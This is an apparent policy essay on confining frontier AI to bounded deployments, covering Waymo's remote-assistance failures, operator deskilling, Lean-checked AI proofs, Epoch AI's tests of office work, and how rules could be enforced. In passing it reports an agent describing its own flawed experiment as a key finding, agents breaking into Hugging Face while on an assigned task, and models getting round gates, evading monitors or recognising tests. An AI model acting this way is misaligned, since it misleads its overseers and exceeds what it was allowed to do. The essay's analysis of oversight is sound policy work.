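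Stopping is a sensible safe state for a single car that cannot handle a situation, but a bad one when dozens of cars stop in the same streets. Stanford CIS observes that some of the cars were blocking each other. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist quoted by Fortune (2025), saw a failure of operational management and no apparent fault in the cars' software.

There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers handling an emergency called the same hotline five times, for 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response.

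### Sizing a team for the wrong kind of failure

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Such a ratio can be adequate on a normal day, but a hypothetical fleet shows how it fails.

Suppose 800 cars share ten assistants, and each request takes one assistant two minutes, so the team can answer 300 an hour. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help about once every four hours of driving, which gives the team roughly 200 requests an hour. If the requests are independent, the hourly number typically varies by about √200, or 14. More than 300 requests in an hour would be above the average by about seven times that amount, which practically never happens. A manager who saw years of such data might even reduce the team.

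Then the power fails, and every car meets a junction it wants to ask about after 30 minutes.

| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time between requests | 4 hours | 30 minutes |
| Requests per hour if the team answers at once | about 200 | 1,500 |
| Assistants needed | 7 | 50 |
| Cars standing in the queue with ten assistants | hardly any | about 640 |

The last figure follows from the team's limit of 300 answers an hour. With 800 cars, each car gets one answer every 2 hours 40 minutes once the queue has settled. It spends 30 minutes of that time driving, two minutes getting help and the remaining 2 hours 8 minutes standing still.

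The same mistake is possible with AI systems that don't move. In the hospital example, twenty AI systems run on one frontier model, and ten people can cover any five of them. If each system is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, more than five will be down together for an average of about one second a year. If the model's maker withdraws it for one day every ten years, the average is 8,640 seconds a year. Nearly all the risk comes from a shared outage, which doesn't appear in the records of separate breakdowns.

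### Practice with the AI switched off

The most direct remedy is to schedule times when people do the job without AI. The evidence for this is indirect but decent, since recent practice predicted how well pilots flew. At Yokkaichi, one eight-hour shift a week without AI would be just under 5% of the time, so the plant would lose about 5% of its steam saving. If four crews took turns, each would work one such shift every four weeks.

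In medicine, patients would bear the harm when doctors practise working without AI. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a sizeable polyp in three to eight more patients per hundred with AI than without it. The experienced ones did no worse without it. In general, practising without AI worsens results most where the AI helps most, which is also where suddenly losing it would do the most harm.

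Owners will be tempted to let such a schedule lapse. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how American aviation regulators have repeatedly told airlines to keep pilots in practice at manual flying. Yet Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* blames restrictive company policies and pilots' fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes for a lack of practice. Plant crews will likewise run few manual shifts if managers hold the waste from those shifts against them.

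Simulator drills avoid the lost production and can include faults. How often people need them depends on the skill. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, found that defibrillation and emergency airway skills decline four to six months after training, and keyhole surgery skills after six to eight. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, students' practical scores had already fallen from 16.3 to 14.8 two months after a refresher. The beginners in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* still had about three quarters of their gain in speed after a year.

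A drill every three months is a reasonable guess for a control room, though nobody has tested it there. For 20 operators, four half-day sessions a year would take 320 hours in total, about a fifth of one full-time job. ENEOS would have less to set up, because it already has the simulator used to train the AI.

What people practise seems to matter as much as how often. Seven of the pilots Casner and colleagues studied had at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, and they handled the failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few familiar faults. If a plant's drills always began with the same jammed valve, operators would learn to handle that fault but not necessarily others.

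### Enough people, or fewer requests

Neither remedy would have helped much in San Francisco, where there were too few people. Keeping 50 assistants on duty for an evening that comes once every several years is hard to justify, so the sensible options are to call in extra staff quickly or to need fewer assistants. Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but couldn't say how many people it had added.

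Waymo's main fix is that it can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut. Cars at dark lights then don't need to contact remote assistance at all, according to the company's product director, quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). In effect, Waymo replaced a human fallback with an automatic rule. Given the 7,000 crossings, that is probably the right choice for dark lights, but it doesn't help with the next common cause, which might be an earthquake or a communications failure that leaves the cars unable to reach anybody.

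A more general option is to shrink the operation as soon as requests surge. In the invented fleet, ten assistants can keep 160 cars moving during the power cut. The company would have to promptly park the other 640 where they won't block anything. Waymo has added an alert for surges in requests about dead traffic lights, which should help it act sooner than it did in December.

The hospital can't pause patient care, but it can split its systems between suppliers. If four different models ran five systems each, its ten people could cover the loss of any one model. The hospital would need four contracts and four sets of tests, and the arrangement fails if the models share a flaw or a data centre.

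A regulator can at least check minimum staffing easily. From July 2026, a California law requires operators of driverless cars to give emergency workers a phone line that reaches a person within 30 seconds. Meeting this requirement doesn't ensure that the person who answers can move the car.

### Proof before approval

San Francisco wants state regulators to go further and require emergency plans that match the size of the fleet, with tabletop exercises and, where a city asks for them, on-road exercises. An equivalent rule for a plant would allow an AI controller to be approved only after a crew has run the unit without it, through a change of feed and at least one simulated fault. Nobody has published a trial of such a rule for AI. The main argument for it is that people are unreliable judges of whether they could cope, as Gillen found with pilots.

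Owners should have to test the fallback they rely on. Google's data centres could return to their ordinary control rules, so a test there should switch to those rules and check the temperatures. Requiring staff to do the AI's job by hand would rule out a use that has a good automatic fallback. But where an owner names a person as the fallback, as at Yokkaichi, a person should have to show that they can do the job.

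A single test at the start would show little about whether people could still take over years later. In early 2022 the Yokkaichi operators would have passed easily, because they were in constant practice. The approval would have to lapse unless the current crew passed again, perhaps once a year and after any large staff turnover. A crew that failed could run the column by hand, with an experienced colleague beside them, until they passed.

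## How much useful work bounded deployments can do

If the law required every use of a frontier model to have a fixed task, a short list of allowed actions and a tested fallback, some valuable uses would become illegal and others would cost more. The loss would be smallest where something much simpler than the model can check its work. Mathematics is the clearest case, and in 2026 AI solved some of its most famous problems.

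### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check it. An author writes a statement and then proves it, mostly with short commands that search for the detailed steps. Lean expands these commands into a complete chain of small steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier theorems. The kernel applies the same test whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and it rejects the proof if any step fails.

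As with Sha's sorted list, checking the answer is far easier than finding it. Retries do no harm, because the kernel always gives the same result for the same proof. The obvious ways to cheat are also easy to look for. An author can fill a gap with "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning, or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the main files of one release contain neither, and that anyone can repeat the checks.

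In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 claim that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the proof and called the new manuscripts a form of raw research data, which mathematicians still have to turn into understanding. The models formalized the proof in Lean the day after finding it, so people could rely on the result before they understood it.

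Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, was in that position a few weeks later. In 2009 he and Andris Ambainis had posed a conjecture which implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer reads than an ordinary computer. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with an unreleased Claude model and its own research software. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through it.

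Some of these proofs are barely readable. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who says she needed AI help to read a paper proving a conjecture she had worked on for years. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was at first 17.4 million lines of Lean. At five seconds a line, a person would need about 12 working years to read it. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

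People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they meant. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that no two positive cubes add up to a third, but forgets to exclude zero. A model can disprove the statement with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean will correctly accept the disproof. Retries are dangerous only when the statement is wrong in this way, because a model that keeps trying will tend to find the mistake.

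Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, looked at 372 results that OpenAI had released four days earlier. About 42% had complete Lean certificates, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports a related discrepancy in OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution. Checking that a formal statement matches the original problem is manageable, because the statement is usually much shorter than its proof, but it takes somebody who knows the subject.

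### General models in a narrow job

Proof search can meet the definition of a bounded deployment. The task is fixed, the model only needs to output a file, and the proof checker Lean checks whether the proof in it is valid. If someone switches the model off, the conjecture stays open and mathematicians keep working as before.

But Lean checks only the proof file. A model with internet access could break into other people's computers while looking for ideas and still return a valid proof. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also working on an assigned task. So the search has to run in a sandbox the model can't escape, and only the file should leave it. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is safe to publish. A valid proof might contain a fast way to break widely used encryption.

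The models behind these results were general. OpenAI says its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 problem in geometry, came from a general-purpose reasoning model rather than one trained specifically for mathematics. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof came from a version of Claude, though Aaronson doesn't know how much the startup's software contributed. A rule that allowed only narrowly trained models would have excluded the models that found these proofs, although a model trained only on mathematics might have found them too.

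Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold. The language models mostly help with reading, writing and coding, so they seem to do different work from the specialised tools.

### Checks that take a laboratory or a committee

Outside mathematics, a check may be reliable but slow. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that 35 of 322 laboratory-made proteins designed with GPT-6.2 bound to their targets. An 89% failure rate would make a refund agent useless, but here the failures use up only laboratory time, because a protein that doesn't bind is just a failed sample. The test shows only whether a protein binds, so somebody still has to find out whether it is toxic.

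Physics has the same problem. The head of Physical Superintelligence, quoted in UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, said that computed results in physics, unlike those in mathematics, have to be tested by experiment.

Sometimes the only available check is expert judgement. On the day OpenAI published its local smoothing proof, it announced a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI withheld this second proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Five experts can review one proof this way, but not hundreds a month.

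### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Most office work can't be checked by a proof checker such as Lean or by a laboratory test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tried models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and designing research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

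In November Epoch tested six models again, including newer ones, and none met the standard for employees on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% on the graders' criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. These results slightly understate the models' ability, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that an earlier model could usually do on the first try.

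A high score still leaves a lot of work for whoever oversees the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a person has to find and fix each mistake, and that a task scoring 65% has failed. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it reported this as a key finding about the models. Finding the mistake required knowing how the experiment worked, so a manager who read only the conclusion would probably have believed it.

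Better models will make fewer mistakes, but Bainbridge's argument about monitoring suggests that reviewers may also catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a model gets 18 items in every 100 wrong and an alert reviewer catches 90% of the errors, so about two get through. If a later model gets only two wrong, but the reviewer has grown bored and catches half, one gets through. The later model makes a ninth as many errors, but the number left after review has fallen by less than half.

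A second model may not be a good replacement for the reviewer, because models in the November test preferred their own output to better human work. A company that used the same model to write and approve its reports would have much weaker protection than Lean gives a mathematician.

Other tests of open-ended work support the same conclusion. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* describes a July experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer research questions from two unpublished papers. The original researchers scored one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

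Models do best on clearly defined tasks, partly because of how companies measure and train them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains that automatic grading limits most tests to clean, closed tasks, and that developers find it harder to improve a model at work that is hard to grade. Closed tasks are also the easiest to fit into a bounded deployment, so limiting AI to such deployments would mainly affect work that models still do less well.

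### How researchers use agents and advice

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that coding agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring model training, 35% at launching a training run and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Monitoring is the easiest of the three to bound, because an agent needs little more than permission to read measurements and call a person.

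The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices and has an interest in showing that its agents are useful, but its researchers also said in a survey that they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power for three months of access to them.

Scientists often use AI for advice. In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a study of more than 1,800 scientists, 68% had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. The scientists tended to stay involved even after delegating a task.

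Neither group is typical of AI users, and the figures don't split AI companies' revenue between advice and agents, so they can't show how much money a restriction would cost.

### An estimate of what would be lost

The estimate below is a judgement about kinds of use, not a measurement. It assumes that the rule applies strictly to every frontier model and that models stay about as capable as they were in late 2026. A use counts as redesigned if it would keep most of its value after its owner removed some tools, added checks or left the last step to a person.

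| Use | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for proofs | Fits unchanged, if the sandbox holds | Lean checks the result |
| Refunds and bookings | Fits unchanged where code already sets the limits | Staff can still do the job |
| Designing proteins | Fits if redesigned | The model sends only designs, and a laboratory screens them before making any |
| Programming | Fits if redesigned | The agent works in a sandbox, and people decide what to install |
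| Updating customer records, filling in forms | Fits if redesigned | Several agents with few actions each replace one general agent |
| Reports and graphics | Fits if redesigned | The agent drafts, and a person publishes |
| Answering whatever a user asks | Lost | It has no fixed task |
| Running a business or a research programme | Mostly lost | The owner wants the agent to choose what to do next |

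Programming is probably the most valuable use in the middle group. Many programmers already test changes before installing them and keep the old version, so the redesign would often be modest. A general office agent would need a bigger redesign. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising calendars, and installing software. The first three could each have their own tool that saves the previous version. Installing software is harder to limit, because the new program can do things that aren't on the agent's list of permitted actions.

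Some deployments could be redesigned with almost no loss of useful work. In February, an Epoch AI researcher asked an agent to copy an article into the group's newsletter, a job that usually took him about two hours. The agent garbled the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. An agent that could edit drafts but not publish them would save nearly as much time, because the researcher's only extra step would be to press that button himself.

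The loss of general advice would be the hardest to defend, because a person can take over from a chatbot that only displays text by closing the window. Exempting such chatbots, as Aguirre's rules largely would, might preserve more value than any other change to the restriction. Software that automatically carries out the advice would need to be excluded, or companies could use the exemption to bring back general agents.

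Giving up open-ended delegation would be a real loss. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of its owner's time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments for the first issues. A bounded agent could read the agendas and draft each issue, but the owner would have to set the prices, deal with customers and decide what to try next, which nobody could do in 20 minutes a month.

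Restricting frontier AI to bounded deployments would also rule out most uses of agents for AI research, apart from jobs such as monitoring. Some supporters of a restriction would count this as a benefit, because they fear AI that speeds up its own development.

The restriction would probably become more of a burden as models improve. Suppose an analyst needs five hours to write a report, or two hours to check and correct a model's draft. While the drafts are unreliable, the analyst has to spend those two hours anyway, so a rule that requires human approval adds no work. Once the drafts are good enough to use unread, the rule adds two hours of work per report, and owners will feel the pressure Gwern predicted to drop it. This could happen quickly. Anthropic's best model in Epoch's October round averaged 65%, and its successor averaged about 82% in November.

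## Whether the restriction could be enforced

Owners will have more reason to loosen the bounds as models improve, so a restriction would need inspectors who can detect this. A government could apply limits at training, release or deployment. Training and release are easier to police because few organisations do either, but only a deployed system has a task, a list of actions and a fallback to inspect.

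### Training

Training a frontier model is hard to hide. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and that satellites can easily spot the data centres, which use as much power as small cities. An inspector could count the chips, compare the electricity use with the AI developer's logs, and add up the computing operations in each training run.

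The total is a poor guide to what the model can do, however. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than a tenth of Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷. A developer could also train in a country without a cap. Miotti accepts that better algorithms and chips could, within a few years, make the necessary resources too small to monitor.

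A training limit also can't confine a general model to a bounded job. But if the law required narrow training, an inspector could examine the training data of a model meant for pumps and reject the model if the data included a large amount of general internet text.

### Release

Before release, an inspector can test the finished model and check which tools the company will offer with it. If the model stays on the company's own computers, the government can also correct a mistake after release. Miotti writes that Anthropic had to disable Mythos after the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using it.

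Customers can add software that turns a model's text into commands, and the developer may never find out. Controls on release also come too late to restrict what a developer does with a model before releasing it, and a foreign developer can avoid them by publishing its model's weights.

### Approval for one installation

Industrial safety rules deal with this by looking at the particular site rather than approving equipment for every use, since a valve that is fine on a water pipe may be dangerous on a chlorine pipe. The American process safety rule, which covers plants holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals, requires a written procedure for changes to a process's technology, equipment or operating procedures, except like-for-like replacements. Before a change takes effect, the employer must consider its effect on safety and train the affected staff. In Britain, the most hazardous sites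 must send regulators a safety report and review it before any modification that could significantly affect the risk of a major accident.

An equivalent approval for AI would cover one system on one column, with a stated list of actions, a gate and a tested fallback. The inspector could compare the system's passwords and network links with the approved list, submit a forbidden setpoint to see whether the gate blocks it, and switch the AI off to see how the crew copes.

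New tools and connections should reopen the approval, because each may give the system another route to the equipment. New data can matter too, because if the model starts reading suppliers' emails, anyone who can email the plant can try to give it instructions. Replacing the model should not weaken a sound gate, but the owner should at least check again that the new model has no way around it.

The restriction would be easiest to enforce at sites regulators already know about. But nobody has a list of all the offices that use AI agents, and a small firm could easily run an agent without telling anyone.

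### How an adviser becomes a controller

Suppose a chemical plant installs a language model to write reports, and its managers make one sensible-looking change every couple of months.

| Month | Change | Manager's reason | What the plant loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The model writes a weekly report from old data | It saves an engineer's afternoon | Nothing |
| March | It reads live data and suggests steam setpoints, which operators type in | The advice is more current | Some of the operators' habit of deciding for themselves |
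| May | Operators accept a suggestion with one click | There are fewer typing errors | The separation between the model and the controls |
| August | Changes of up to 2% go through unless somebody objects within five minutes | Operators accept nearly all of them anyway | Human approval of each action |
| October | The model can postpone sensor checks | Maintenance interrupts production less | Measurements that the model can't influence |
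| December | One operator covers the night shift instead of two | There is little to do | Half the people who could take over at night |

In January the plant can switch the model off and lose only a report. By December the model runs the column, although nobody proposed that it should.

The 2% limit also allows large changes to build up over time. If the model raises the setpoint by 2% every five minutes, after an hour the setpoint is 1.02¹² = 1.27 times its original value. An absolute range would prevent this, for example by keeping the setpoint within 5% of a value that an engineer has approved.

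A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before it may well approve every change. Comparing each version with the last one that passed a full test would make the drift obvious. The new connection in May and the new procedure in August would both count as changes under the American rule. The cut in staff is easier to miss because the rule's list of changes doesn't mention staffing by name.

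### Inside the laboratory

A rule about customers' deployments would not cover the testing and research a developer does before release, even if those deployments were well inspected. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during such work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months.

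Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American law to cover this period. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that his proposal would make companies assess the risks before each training run and before using a model internally. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable, and Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that safety research is exempt and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

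Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. According to Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, writing in Townhall, the leading developers agreed at the White House to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe what such evaluators could examine. The company would log every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips, for how long and with what data or model. An auditor would then check how much of the total computing went into making models more capable.

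Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could withstand a company that wanted to cheat. The company could run jobs on computers outside the log or mislabel capability research. They estimate that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%, which is still 60,000 chips in a laboratory with a million. To enforce bounded deployment, auditors would also need to know which tools and passwords each internal agent had.

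### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model, monitor its use or limit its tools. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, a language model researcher, measured how far such models trail the best closed ones. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he compared the day each open model's weights became public with the day a closed model with at least the same score was first available.

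The gap was mostly between two and six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon's Ergo 175. If American companies stopped selling general agents tomorrow, people could still use models about as good as the ones those companies sold earlier in the year.

The best open models need large machines to run, which makes them easier for inspectors to find. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that the setup described by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, uses at least 64 specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A government could require companies that rent out large machines to identify their customers, but it would be much less likely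 to find a weaker model on somebody's own server.

Banning open models is politically difficult too. In July 2026 the White House hinted that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. Within days, according to ＠IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models.

### The bills against superintelligence

The MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drawn up by ControlAI in the British parliament on 8 September 2026. It would apply mainly to development. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get round the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Developing or deploying such a system could carry a life sentence, and companies could be fined 10% of their worldwide turnover.

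The draft also covers work inside laboratories. Government-designated suppliers of computing power would have to record their customers, and inspectors could test a company's models without the company watching. Developers would have to take precautions against improving four skills, including hacking and the ability to acquire money independently. An AI could not carry out AI research with "material autonomy", but research doesn't meet that definition if a person approves the aims and methods before each main stage. The draft doesn't specify how careful the approval has to be, so a cursory one might be enough.

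The ban doesn't cover an ordinary plant controller. It also doesn't cover many open-ended agents, because the draft doesn't require a fixed task or a fallback. The draft makes no exception for research meant to do good, or for the armed forces. It excludes activity that takes place wholly abroad, so a laboratory working entirely in California would commit no offence.

The bill is unlikely to pass. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual MPs rarely become law because parliament gives them little time. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government won't support the bill but is exploring narrower measures on national security.

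In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced legislation to ban superintelligence and seek an international ban. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, adds that ControlAI has given congressional offices its own draft, which would let other AI development for defence and economic competitiveness continue. He doesn't describe any exemptions in the Sanders and Casar legislation. As he describes them, both American proposals target a kind of system, so like the British draft they would not restrict most uses of today's models.

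### The companies' proposals to limit capability

OpenAI has proposed limiting how capable models become. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, that developers agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, a typical probability of 37%. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further surprises at around 0.7 and wants developers to stop at an agreed value until they can monitor models better.

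OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry limits on AI tied to a perplexity metric but did not name a value for them. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he also left open who would verify compliance. A week later, OpenAI's leaders backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They said the conditions for passing the first limit should focus on whether people can monitor the models, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

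Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the disclosure but objects that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scored on Anthropic's internal index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
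|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had already conceded that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and these figures show that the missed gains can be large enough to make it rank two models in the wrong order.

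凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes Kaplan's other two objections. A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger but are harder to inspect, because the results depend on which tests are chosen, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

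Capability limits and bounded deployment could work together. A rule on uses could keep even a weak model away from payment passwords, and a capability limit would make models less able to get round a gate.

### Partial enforcement

A government can inspect power stations, waterworks and chemical plants even if it can't inspect every office. These sites have fixed addresses, most already have regulators, and they can't move abroad to avoid a rule. Whether the model came from Anthropic or a free download matters little there, because the inspector checks what the AI can do to the equipment.

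Opponents can reply that a rule enforced only in some places pushes risky use into others. A water company forbidden to let an agent plan its repairs might hire a contractor who uses one, and the inspector would see only the finished plan. Users switch when a model won't help them. ＠IT reports that when Hugging Face came under attack, closed models refused to assist its defence because of their safeguards, so it used GLM, an open Chinese model. Switching helped Hugging Face, but people with worse intentions can do it as easily.

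Whether a partly enforced rule helps depends on how many owners hide what they do and how much riskier hiding makes it. Suppose a share h of owners go underground and become m times as risky as before, while everyone else complies and cuts their risk to a tenth. The total risk, compared with having no rule, is

h × m + (1 − h) × 0.1

If 5% of power companies hid their AI, the rule would backfire only if hidden use was more than 18 times as risky as open use. If 80% of small offices hid theirs, it would backfire if hidden use was more than about 1.2 times as risky. These percentages are invented, but a controller wired to a power station is surely harder to hide than an agent on an office computer.

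Risky work could also move to other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. It concludes that American limits on computing would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, and that delaying releases might not shrink it at all, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. Rules for power stations and waterworks should affect the lead even less, since a laboratory doesn't need to run either to train its next model.
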